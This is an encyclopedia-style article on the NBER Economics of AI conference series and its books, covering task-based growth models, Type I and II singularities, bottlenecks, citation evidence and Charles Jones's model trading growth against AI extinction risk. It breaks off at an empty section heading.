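# Influence of the NBER Economics of AI series on economists' treatment of advanced AI

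## The NBER series and how widely its work has been taken up

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is a private, nonprofit organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the main research network of American economists. Most of its members are university professors, who release their papers through its working-paper series well before a journal publishes them. The NBER also holds conferences and publishes books based on many of them. It held its first conference on the economics of artificial intelligence in Toronto in September 2017. The series has since produced two general volumes, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda* (the 2019 volume) and *The Economics of Transformative AI* (the 2026 volume).

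Very advanced AI went from a side topic in the series in 2017 to the assigned topic by 2025. Whether the series led other economists to make the same shift is harder to establish, because AI improved so much over those eight years that they might well have done so without any conference.

Some terms recur throughout this literature. Transformative AI means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work, and so change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related term for a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence in general rather than at one task. A superintelligence is a machine far beyond that level. Explosive growth is economic growth about ten times faster than today's, roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more. A Type I singularity is growth that keeps accelerating without bound, and a Type II singularity is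 output that becomes infinite in finite time. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

Economists analyze these possibilities with a few standard tools. In a task-based model, output comes from many tasks, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, each input remains essential. Essential tasks that are hard to improve become bottlenecks that limit growth when everything else becomes cheap, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. If someone would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the implied value is $10 million.

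### From Toronto to Stanford

The organisers of the Toronto conference asked invitees to "imagine back to 1995 when the internet was about to become a thing", and to consider what would have happened to research on it if leading economists had met then to set an agenda. They wanted to set such an agenda for AI, looking 20 years ahead. In their *Introduction* to the 2019 volume, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote that this was needed because there was little economics research on AI, and what there was drew on older technologies such as factory robots. Each author wrote on a topic within their expertise, another economist discussed each paper, and the editors welcomed "informed speculation". Three prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, came to describe what the technology could do and what they expected of it.

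The conference had support from the Sloan Foundation, NBER's Economics Digitization Initiative, the Creative Destruction Lab at the University of Toronto and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. It ran on 13 and 14 September, and the University of Chicago Press published the book in May 2019, according to the cover page of one chapter, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*.

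NBER kept holding conferences on the subject, and a specialised book followed, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: Health Care Challenges*, dated 2024 in CitEc, the citation index of the economics database RePEc. In September 2025, Ajay Agrawal, an editor of the 2019 volume, ran a conference on transformative AI at Stanford with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. The conference's sixteen studies make up the 2026 volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. NBER's announcement lists "possible existential risks to humanity" among the book's subjects.

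### The two introductions

The 2019 editors, Agrawal and colleagues, distinguished three things that people call artificial intelligence. Machine learning is a tool for prediction in the statistical sense of using available information to fill in missing information. AGI is a hypothetical machine with general intelligence. Automation is a process that AI may speed up. The editors wrote that most of the chapters deal with machine learning. Superintelligent machines were "not a focal aspect of any chapter", though several chapters touched on them, and the editors thought the subject worth exploring regardless of how soon such machines might arrive.

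The first book does discuss very advanced AI in places. Its growth chapter covers singularities, and Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz end their chapter on inequality by speculating about superhuman AI. Patrick Francois, discussing the growth chapter, raises what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the value-loading problem, the difficulty of telling a very capable machine what to optimise. He connects it to Kenneth Arrow's theorem on the impossibility of aggregating preferences. But the editors' introduction doesn't mention human extinction. The editors describe a common theme of the chapters as the view that slowing scientific progress would be costly, even if it were possible.

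At Stanford the organisers gave authors a new assignment. Brynjolfsson told them to "suspend disbelief" and assume that something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists, a phrase from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe this as millions of systems at or above the level of the world's best minds in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Authors then worked out the consequences for their own fields, from market structure to public finance. The book closes with a chapter by Charles Jones on how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk.

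The chapters by Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give the cleanest comparison between the two books, because the same three people wrote for both. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2018), a decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always pays the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. A machine can predict the state, but someone still has to work out what each action would be worth in each state. They call this judgment, and it takes effort. Cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable as long as judging is not too difficult, which leaves a natural role for people. In 2025 they modelled AI as "genius on demand". In that model, routine workers apply existing knowledge and geniuses create new knowledge. AI pushes human geniuses toward more novel problems and may displace routine workers altogether.

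At least ten of the sixteen studies in the 2026 volume also have an author who wrote for the 2019 volume. These authors include Stiglitz, Korinek, Susan Athey, Betsey Stevenson, Pascual Restrepo, and Charles and Benjamin Jones, who both worked on the growth chapter. So the shift between the books is largely a shift in what one group of economists agreed to write about. It is weaker evidence of a change across the profession, and weaker still of a change in what economists believe, because accepting an assumption for the length of a chapter doesn't mean assigning it a probability. The editors ask only for a "non-zero probability", and they describe bottlenecks as a recurring theme that tempers predictions of explosive growth.

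Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, connects the two. His remarks at the Toronto conference form the last chapter of the 2019 volume and end with the view that computers will eventually be able to do nearly everything people can. He said of the brain, "It is made of meat, but it's a computer", and added that human judgment suffers from noise as well as bias, whereas machines can be consistent. Agrawal opened the Stanford conference by reading passages from the talk aloud. Kahneman's closing view, which the editors had used in the first book to illustrate a possibility outside the main line of research, became the premise of the second book.

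The organisers also wrote a new agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), which sets out nine "Grand Challenges". Growth, innovation and the distribution of income are familiar topics for economists. The other six are power over decisions, geoeconomics (economic rivalry between states), the flow of information, the risks AI poses to safety, people's well-being, and the course of the transition itself. The 2019 volume had four themes: AI as a general purpose technology (one that, like electricity, spreads through most industries and keeps improving), its effect on growth and jobs, its regulation, and its use in economic research. The clearest additions since then are safety and who holds decision-making power. The agenda was formally published in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, so its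 publication there is little evidence of what economics journals would accept.

### Who cites the chapters

In November 2024, CitEc's page *Charles I. Jones* (2024) listed 121 citations of the growth chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, and 2 of a later paper by Charles Jones alone, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, on whether the gains from AI justify a risk of extinction. EconPapers, which draws on the same data, has more recent counts. It lists a chapter and its earlier working paper separately, and their counts can differ a great deal. The productivity chapter by Brynjolfsson and colleagues has 53 citations for the book version and 180 for the working paper. The fairest comparison uses working papers throughout, including Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*.

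| Working paper | Subject | Citations | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Why AI has not yet raised measured productivity | 180 | 21 May 2026 |
| Aghion and colleagues | AI and economic growth | 137 | 24 April 2026 |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Inequality and unemployment | 64 | 31 May 2026 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Prediction and judgment | 14 | 7 January 2026 |
| Jones | Growth against extinction risk | 2 | 27 September 2025 |

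The low figure for Jones needs correcting because his paper, *The AI Dilemma*, later came out in a journal. IDEAS, another RePEc site, lists 17 works citing the journal version as of May 2026. The difference in citations between the paper and the growth chapter remains large, partly because the paper is six years newer.

These numbers are respectable but not extraordinary. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which Jones wrote with three other economists and which also began as an NBER working paper in 2017, had 433 citations in CitEc when the AI growth chapter had 121. The book was also not always the main way its ideas spread. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb put their argument about prediction into a 2019 article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which had 96 citations in CitEc in November 2024, against 10 for their chapter. The 2019 volume as a whole had 191. RePEc covers economics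 best and misses citations in many other places, so these counts are more useful for comparison than as totals.

The subjects of the citing papers matter more than their number. IDEAS lists about 110 works that cite *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, counting different versions of a paper once. Judging by their titles, most concern industrial robots, employment, wages, firm performance or energy use, and around twenty are about China. They include papers on robots and crime, AI and carbon emissions in Chinese cities, and automation and care for the elderly. Only a handful come near advanced AI, such as Jakub Growiec's model of an economy built from hardware and software, and a research agenda for forecasting AI progress. None of the titles contains the words "superintelligence", "singularity" or "extinction". Titles are a crude guide, since a paper on robot taxes may well discuss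 full automation, but if the chapter had turned its readers' attention to radical outcomes, more of the titles would probably reflect that.

Some of the citations come from within the series. At least four other chapters of the 2019 volume cite the growth chapter. IDEAS lists seven works that cite the chapter on prediction by Agrawal and colleagues. Two are from NBER's AI books, and the other five are about productivity, robots and how people make decisions with help from machines.

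By contrast, six of the 16 titled works listed as citing Jones's *The AI Dilemma* deal with AGI, superintelligence, transformative AI or extinction. Two are papers by Growiec and Klaus Prettner on the economics of doom, and another, by Gans, is about whether socially minded corporate governance could control an AGI. The other ten include work on pricing algorithms and deceptive news. The group is small, with Growiec, Gans and Yongheng Hu accounting for half of the 16. Still, *The AI Dilemma* is the only paper by a leading growth economist in these lists that has drawn a recognisable group of economists into writing about extinction, and it belongs to neither volume.

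### AI in the wider run of economics papers

Citations to particular chapters miss the influence on economists who take up a subject without citing the people who first made it respectable. Counts of the words in economics papers might catch some of that. The economist Tyler Cowen, who contributed to the 2019 volume, co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Its post *AI-engaged economics papers are growing rapidly* reports a finding by Eamon Duede and co-authors that the share of economics papers that are about AI or use it rose tenfold in five years, to 5 percent. This measure combines studying AI with using it as a research tool, so a paper that uses a language model to classify court records counts the same as one that models an intelligence explosion.

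A much larger study, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, covers 281,102 working papers and journal articles from 1985 to 2025. Its author searched their titles and abstracts for 5,107 two- and three-word phrases that each appeared at least 250 times, and traced how fast each spread and faded. NBER papers make up more than a tenth of the sample. The author lists the impact of artificial intelligence among the policy debates of the 2020s, along with place-based policies and supply chain disruptions.

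That classification matters because the categories rose and faded at different speeds. Policy phrases took an average of 4.6 years to climb from half their peak use to the peak, compared with 10.4 years for phrases about empirical methods. They then lost half their peak use in 8.8 years, compared with 14.1 for theoretical concepts. Interest in policy topics usually followed the news. If AI behaves like the other policy topics in the sample, economists' attention to it would have risen sharply in the 2020s with or without a conference in 2017. In that case, a conference would have a more lasting influence by introducing theoretical concepts than by introducing a subject.

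The Philadelphia Fed author also ranked papers by how much new language they used relative to others from the same year. Papers rich in new phrases had more than twice the citations of traditional ones. But among papers published in the 53 journals in the data, they were 50 percent less likely to be in a top journal, after controlling for citations. The study does not isolate papers on AI, so it does not show whether editors resisted this subject in particular. Its findings suggest why an organisation like NBER could matter to economists working on something new, because NBER's working papers and books offer a prestigious outlet that does not depend on journal editors.

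### Did the series make the subject respectable?

The claim that NBER made advanced AI a respectable topic is plausible, and some of the evidence fits it. NBER's standing is high, and its digitization programme, whose name did not mention AI in 2017, had become the Digital Economics and Artificial Intelligence Initiative by the time of the Stanford conference. The Sloan Foundation still supports it, now together with Microsoft, which has a large commercial stake in AI. In January 2025, Charles Jones said in a talk at the International Monetary Fund that he was drawing heavily on the 2019 growth chapter. His slides, Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, include a section on possible catastrophic risks. Work from an NBER book thus directly reached a major policy institution, although it was presented there by one of the book's own authors.

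*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) met the stricter test of journal acceptance when it appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a selective journal of the American Economic Association. NBER helped to circulate the paper, but its share of the credit is harder to judge because Jones had already presented the work in May 2023, in an online lecture series run from Princeton (Markus' Academy, 2023). A draft on NBER's conference site is dated 12 September 2023, and the NBER working paper followed in November.

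There was also a precedent for writing about a singularity through NBER. William Nordhaus of Yale, a leading economist, released "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" as an NBER working paper in 2015, two years before the Toronto conference. The growth chapter by Aghion and colleagues cites the paper, which the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published in 2021.

The evidence on training and institution-building points to other organisations more often than to NBER. Korinek's curriculum vitae (2021) lists a PhD-level course on the economics of AI that he began teaching on Coursera that year. By mid-2025 he also led a research network on AI at the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European counterpart to NBER, and a new initiative on the economics of transformative AI at the University of Virginia. He had written for the 2019 volume and may have owed some of his standing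 to it, but other organisations paid for and hosted much of what he built. Other organisations also funded his chapter in that volume. In it, Korinek and Stiglitz thank the conference participants for their comments, and they thank a private foundation, a project at the Roosevelt Institute and the Institute for New Economic Thinking for financial support. Their thanks for comments show that the participants helped with the paper, but do not show that the conference brought Korinek and Stiglitz to the subject.

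Citation and phrase counts cannot show how much the series contributed, because the largest shock to the field came in the middle of the period, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months before Jones gave his Princeton lecture. Any rise in papers on AI after that release could reflect the conferences, the chatbots, the stronger systems that followed, or researchers outside economics who had long been raising the question of extinction. These causes also influenced one another. Better AI gave NBER a reason to hold the Stanford conference, and the earlier conferences had left a group of economists ready to write for it.

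The effect of the series is somewhat easier to see from 2017 to 2022, when the series was running and ChatGPT did not yet exist. The works from those years that cite the growth chapter are overwhelmingly about robots, jobs and firms, and interest in those subjects was already rising before the Toronto conference. Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo had released their model of the race between machine and man in 2016, the same year the White House issued several reports on AI and the economy. To isolate the effect of the series, one would want to compare economists who attended the early conferences with similar economists who did not, and see which turned to advanced AI before ChatGPT drew wider attention to it.

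## Models of growth under advanced AI

The growth chapter of the 2019 volume addresses why growth rates in rich countries have stayed steady through two centuries of automation, and whether AI will end that steadiness, as some technologists expect. Aghion and colleagues began with a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which machines take over more and more tasks. In Zeira's model, automation raises both the growth rate and capital's share of income. Neither rose much in the United States for most of the twentieth century, so Aghion and colleagues changed how the tasks combine.

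### Tasks, machines and bottlenecks

In their version the economy makes its output, Y, from a very large number of tasks. If X_i is the amount of task i that gets done, then

Y = A · [∫ X_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

where A is the general level of technology and ρ governs how easily one task can stand in for another. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). A negative ρ therefore means an elasticity below one, so every task is essential. People do each task until someone automates it, and from then on capital does it. With a share b of the tasks automated, the economy spreads its capital K over those tasks and its workers L over the rest:

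Y = A · [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With an elasticity of one half, ρ is −1, and one unit of every task gives an output of 1. If machines then do half the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, while people do the other half as before, the free tasks drop out of the sum and Y = 1/0.5. Output doubles and can rise no further. If 90 percent of the tasks become free, the limit is 1/0.1, a tenfold rise.

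Those limits apply only if workers stay in their original tasks. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, which still limit output, but at a higher level. With half the tasks automated, each remaining task gets twice the labour and the limit rises from 2 to 4. With 90 percent automated, it rises from 10 to 100.

This movement of workers also explains steady growth in the model. Suppose that each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks that people still do. With an elasticity of one half, output per worker then grows by about 2 percent a year in the long run, while the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent without reaching it. In the paper's simulation of this kind of path, workers still earn about two thirds of all income at the end, because the few tasks they still do are essential and expensive. The result requires that automation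 not run too far ahead of saving. Within that limit, growth statistics can look normal even when automation is almost complete.

### Automated research and the two singularities

Growth in the long run depends on new ideas, so Aghion and colleagues next applied the same task model to research. How fast technology improves depends on research effort and on the stock of ideas already found:

dA/dt = (research effort) × A^φ

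The parameter φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is below one, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and sustaining the growth rate requires a growing number. Gradual automation can replace that increase by concentrating the same researchers on fewer and fewer tasks.

Full automation of research changes the equation more drastically. Capital now supplies the research effort, and capital grows along with technology. Treating the two as proportional gives

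dA/dt = g · A^(1+φ)

with g as the starting growth rate. If A starts at 1 and φ is positive, the solution is A = (1 − gφt)^(−1/φ), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(gφ). For g = 0.02 and φ = 0.5 that takes 100 years. In the model output rises in step with A, so output becomes infinite too. This is the Type II singularity.

On the way to that endpoint, growth starts at 2 percent a year, reaches 4 percent only in year 50, and passes 20 percent in year 90. By then A is 100 times its starting value, compared with about 6 times under steady 2 percent growth. The time to the endpoint is also very sensitive to φ. It is 500 years at φ = 0.1. At φ = 0, growth stays at 2 percent forever, and when φ is negative, growth slows down.

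In a Type I singularity, the growth rate never stops rising but is finite on any given date. This can happen without automated research. If machines do every task in production, output is A × K, where K is the capital stock and A is output per unit of capital. Output then grows at the rate g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of A, s the share of output saved and δ the rate at which capital wears out. If g is 2 percent, s is 20 percent, δ is 5 percent and each unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output a year, growth is just under 4 percent. It rises to about 10 percent when A doubles and to about 24 percent when A doubles again.

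Aghion and colleagues also showed that a Type II singularity can occur with some tasks still in human hands, provided the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. Let α be the automated share of production tasks, β the automated share of research tasks, and σ the strength of technology's effect on output. The condition is

γ = [σ/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)] > 1

Better technology raises output and therefore investment, and the extra capital speeds up research, which improves technology further. γ is the ratio of the technology gain from one round of this loop to the gain from the round before, so the gains grow each round if γ is above one.

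Nordhaus's 2015 paper on an economic singularity was the forerunner of this analysis. Nordhaus asked what happens if computers make it so easy to substitute capital for labour that the elasticity of substitution between them rises above one. Accumulating capital is then enough to sustain growth. But technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model, so output does not feed back into research.

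The paper then spent several pages on what might prevent these explosions. Some essential tasks may resist automation. Good ideas may run out, in which case AI "may resolve a problem with the fishermen" without changing what is in the pond. Physical law may limit an essential input even under a superintelligence. For example, computers had become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants had improved only modestly, and growth had not accelerated. Finally, if each invention quickly displaces the last, inventors may not earn enough to justify the effort.

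### The Unjournal evaluations

In 2023 The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research outside the journal system, published two signed evaluations of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues. The more enthusiastic was *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* by Philip Trammell (2023), an economist then at Oxford. He gave the chapter 92 out of 100 and called it "the best economics paper published to date" on a subject he considered possibly the most important in history. He thought all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory should include its model of steady growth under automation.

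Trammell's main objection was that the paper played down its most radical result. As α approaches one in the condition for γ, so that machines do all of production, the first fraction grows without limit, and γ exceeds one however quickly ideas become harder to find. General AI that automates both production and research therefore always yields a Type II singularity in this model. Trammell wrote that this "could have been the paper's headline result," but the authors never quite stated it and ended with the roadblocks instead. He guessed that they expected other economists to react badly to models in which machines replace people altogether. He also pointed out that Francois, their discussant, had readily accepted that general AI might come soon.

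Trammell also found errors, including one in the proof that γ > 1 is enough, though the result still holds. On the corrected copy of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, Charles Jones marks the last step of the algebra as wrong and credits Trammell with a valid proof. In January 2026, Jones posted a neater proof in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced it at his request.

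The other evaluator, Seth Benzell, who also works on the economics of automation, gave the chapter 80 in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (2023). He praised its classification of singularities as the best he had seen but found the section on firms disappointing. His chief complaint was that the chapter assumes people always save the same fraction of income. In his own work with co-authors, young people save out of their wages and old people spend, so saving falls when automation moves income from the young to the old. In some cases, later generations end up poorer than they would have been without automation, an outcome the 2019 model cannot produce.

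Aghion and colleagues replied that the evaluators "make many excellent points, and we agree with them all". They traced the chapter's sprawl to the Toronto conference, which had brought the three of them together. This is fairly direct evidence that the chapter exists because of the series. The push to take the chapter's most extreme implication seriously came instead from a reader at Oxford.

### Trammell and Korinek's survey

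That reader, Philip Trammell, had already surveyed the field with Anton Korinek in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre where economists and philosophers studied how to do the most good, issued the survey as a working paper in 2020. Trammell and Korinek hoped to explain singularities to economists and economics to people who already believed in singularities. NBER released a version in October 2023. Trammell and Korinek rewrote the paper in September 2025, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published it in 2026.

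The 2023 abstract opens with the long record of stable growth and includes the statement that AI "may be transformative". Its conclusion is that sufficiently advanced AI would probably let capital both reproduce and improve itself, with each speeding up growth. The 2025 abstract opens with the possible "near arrival" of systems that can automate essentially all work. It makes a stronger claim about production, that full automation alone would "dramatically raise the growth rate". Its claim about research is more qualified, since automating research "may not" produce faster growth "in isolation". It also has a sentence on wages, which the 2023 abstract does not mention.

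The finding on production rests on the fact that economic growth increases the number of machines but not the number of people. Once machines can do the work, including building more machines, the supply of labour no longer limits what additional capital can produce. If the machines also improve, growth keeps accelerating. Trammell and Korinek address Benzell's worry about saving and show that, under standard assumptions about investors, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent this. Their calculation assumes that investors plan over an unlimited horizon, so it does not fully answer his case, in which each generation must save afresh out of its wages.

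Natural resources are a more serious limit on growth. They earn less than 5 percent of income today. If their share held at 5 percent and machines did everything else, growth would settle at a steady rate instead of accelerating forever. Technological progress of 1 percent a year would then support annual growth of 20 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent when capital earns a third of income.

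The effect of automating research alone is less certain. It depends on the ratio of the benefit of extra research effort to the speed at which ideas get harder to find. If the ratio is above one, automating research is enough to make technological progress explosive. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors put the ratio at about one third for the economy as a whole, far too low for this to happen. At that value, automation raises the long-run rate of technological progress only from a third to a half of the rate of population growth. Progress could still surge temporarily by a large amount. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total computing power of such chips has been doubling about every ten months.

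When AI automates research and part of production together, the two reinforce each other. The ratio then only has to exceed labour's share of income in production. With a ratio of one third, capital's share would have to pass two thirds, about double what it is now, for growth to head toward a Type II singularity. Trammell and Korinek also qualify Trammell's earlier "always" by noting that if natural resources are essential and irreplaceable, growth eventually slows even with everything automated, though only after a long acceleration.

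The average wage equals output times labour's share, divided by the number of workers. In most of these cases output grows rapidly while labour's share falls sharply, so wages can rise or fall. The table gives Trammell and Korinek's long-run results for automated production.

| How well machines replace people | Natural resources | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well, but imperfectly | No constraint | Keeps accelerating | Rise rapidly |
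| Perfectly | No constraint | Keeps accelerating | Stagnate |
| Well, but imperfectly | Constant share of income | Higher, but steady | Rise or fall |
| Perfectly | Constant share of income | Higher, but steady | Fall toward zero |

Wages rise in the top row because even a slight difference between people and machines makes people more valuable as machines become abundant. Scarce land or energy puts downward pressure on wages, because an additional worker adds less to output as machines multiply. The table assumes that technical progress improves only machines. Progress that also makes people more productive can raise wages even when machines are perfect substitutes, if scarce resources do not limit output. Even without a resource limit, wages can fall if better robots draw investment away from the equipment people use.

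Much of this framework comes from the 2019 volume. The Oxford version uses the names Type I and Type II from Aghion and colleagues, and the 2025 version uses their task model and their condition for explosive growth with partial automation. It also draws on two other chapters, one by Korinek and Stiglitz on fixed resources and one by Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl on discovery as the combining of old ideas. Other parts have no link to NBER's AI conferences. Robin Hanson had modelled an economy of intelligent machines in 2001, and Anders Sandberg had surveyed mathematical models of the singularity in 2013. The figures on chips come from the research group Epoch AI, and those on software progress from Forethought, another research organisation outside academic economics. Trammell and Korinek therefore took much of their formal language from the series, while the question, the first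 publisher and much of the evidence for radical outcomes came from elsewhere. Academic economics and these outside groups have since grown closer. Trammell now works at both Epoch AI and Stanford, where he works with Brynjolfsson and Charles Jones, according to Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* page.

### Bottlenecks against explosive growth

The 2026 volume returns to bottlenecks and treats full automation as a serious possibility. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The harmonic formula from the earlier example shows how these interact. If AI does half of the research tasks ten times as fast as people, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Making the AI infinitely fast at those tasks raises the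 factor only to 2, while having the original AI do 90 percent of the tasks raises it to 5.3. In this example, expanding the share of tasks AI performs speeds up research far more than making it better at the tasks it already does, which is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence confined to some parts of research would transform the whole.

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a different conclusion by assuming that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work. People may still do some supplementary work, but growth now follows the expansion of computing power. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what a worker does. If an hour of someone's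 work takes $5 worth of computing, the hourly wage tends to $5. Labour's share of income falls to zero, as it does in most of Trammell and Korinek's cases. Restrepo credits their work among his influences.

In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch, made a detailed case for explosive growth outside the series. They argued that AI workers can multiply with output in a way that people cannot, and that this, combined with new ideas, makes growth self-reinforcing. They also argued that the AI workforce could expand very quickly and that rapid automation would itself bring a burst of output. They considered objections including regulation and bottlenecks and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, though they did not claim high confidence. Trammell and Korinek report that Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds that growth would rise at least tenfold if AGI arrives this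 century.

The two camps disagree less than it first appears, because bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, while explosive growth refers to how fast it rises. In the earlier example, 90 percent of tasks become free and output can rise only tenfold. If that rise takes fifty years, growth averages a little under 5 percent a year. If it takes eight, growth averages about 33 percent a year, which is explosive by the usual definition, and then stops. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against unlimited growth but a much weaker one against a decade of upheaval. The two camps mainly disagree about how quickly automation would spread and whether it would stall with essential work still undone.

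Economists connected with the series have engaged for some time with outside arguments for explosive growth. Benjamin Jones reviewed Tom Davidson's 2021 report on the subject, written for the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, he called the report thought-provoking and balanced. In the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones considers an acceleration distinctly possible but expects weak links to slow it. He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

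### What the models can and cannot show

Models of this kind show which assumptions lead to which outcomes. In the equations of Aghion and colleagues, it follows mathematically that a γ above one produces a Type II singularity. Whether γ will exceed one is an empirical question, and the available estimates are mixed. The economy-wide ratio of one third rules out an explosion from automated research alone. However, Trammell and Korinek derive a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software, although progress in both may have depended on discoveries in other industries.

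The ratio doesn't settle the matter either, because economists can estimate it without learning its two parts. The same estimate could mean that ideas get harder to find very quickly, or that they hardly get harder to find but extra researchers add very little. In the second case, automating research might leave growth almost unchanged. All these estimates also come from research by people, and AI could change the quantities they measure, for example by working with more ideas at once than any person can.

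Present-day statistics are a poor guide to whether explosive growth is coming. Nordhaus proposed watching for signs of an approaching singularity, such as capital becoming an easy substitute for labour or computing taking a fast-growing share of investment. Trammell and Korinek found no such signs in data up to 2025. But they add that if explosive growth begins in research, the economic data should, in theory, give very little warning.

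Economists can use the same tools and still reach opposite conclusions. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe the profession as far from a consensus on AI and growth, with wide disagreement between Acemoglu and Charles Jones, two of its most prolific growth theorists. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) traces such differences to assumptions about how knowledge is produced. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) goes further, stressing that theory alone can predict little about familiar economic variables, even assuming full automation.

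In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) make the crucial assumption, the path of AI capabilities to 2030, an explicit input to their model. They estimate output, wages and unemployment on three paths, which they call modest, substantial and extreme, without predicting which one AI will take. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

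## Models that weigh growth against extinction risk

The growth models leave out the possibility that the AI behind the growth kills everyone. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the growth chapter of the 2019 volume, added that possibility in *The AI Dilemma*. He argued that growth and extinction risk should be considered together because an AI able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. He asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

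### When to stop

The decision-maker in the model is a social planner, an imaginary ruler who maximises the total well-being of the population. The planner chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that raises growth to g a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of δ. Consumption per person then rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which survivors consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare is

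W = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT))

where N is the population, ρ the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and u(c) the utility a person gets from a year of consumption c. Death has a utility of zero.

One more year of AI brings a probability δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner keeps going while the gain exceeds the loss and stops when they are equal:

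v(c) = u(c) / [c · u′(c)] = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the cases Jones concentrates on, it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. The population size N and the discount rate ρ cancel out, so neither affects the stopping point.

Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v, the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, is about 6 today. He sets the growth rate g at 10 percent and the annual extinction risk δ at 1 percent, which means the planner stops when v reaches g/δ, or 10. With logarithmic utility and today's consumption set to 1, v equals 6 + ln(c), so it reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4 and consumption is 55 times today's level. That takes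 40 years at 10 percent growth. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

If δ is 2 percent instead, g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life already exceeds that, so the planner never turns the AI on. The answer also changes sharply with risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent, so the planner runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4 percent risk.

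These results are sensitive even to the choice of consumption figure. In his later work on safety spending, Jones puts consumption per person at $56,000, which would lower the starting value of v from 6 to about 4.5. With logarithmic utility and a 2 percent yearly risk, the planner would then run the AI for about five years instead of not running it at all. At a 1 percent yearly risk, the run would lengthen to 55 years, with a 42 percent chance of extinction.

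### Infinite consumption and longer lives

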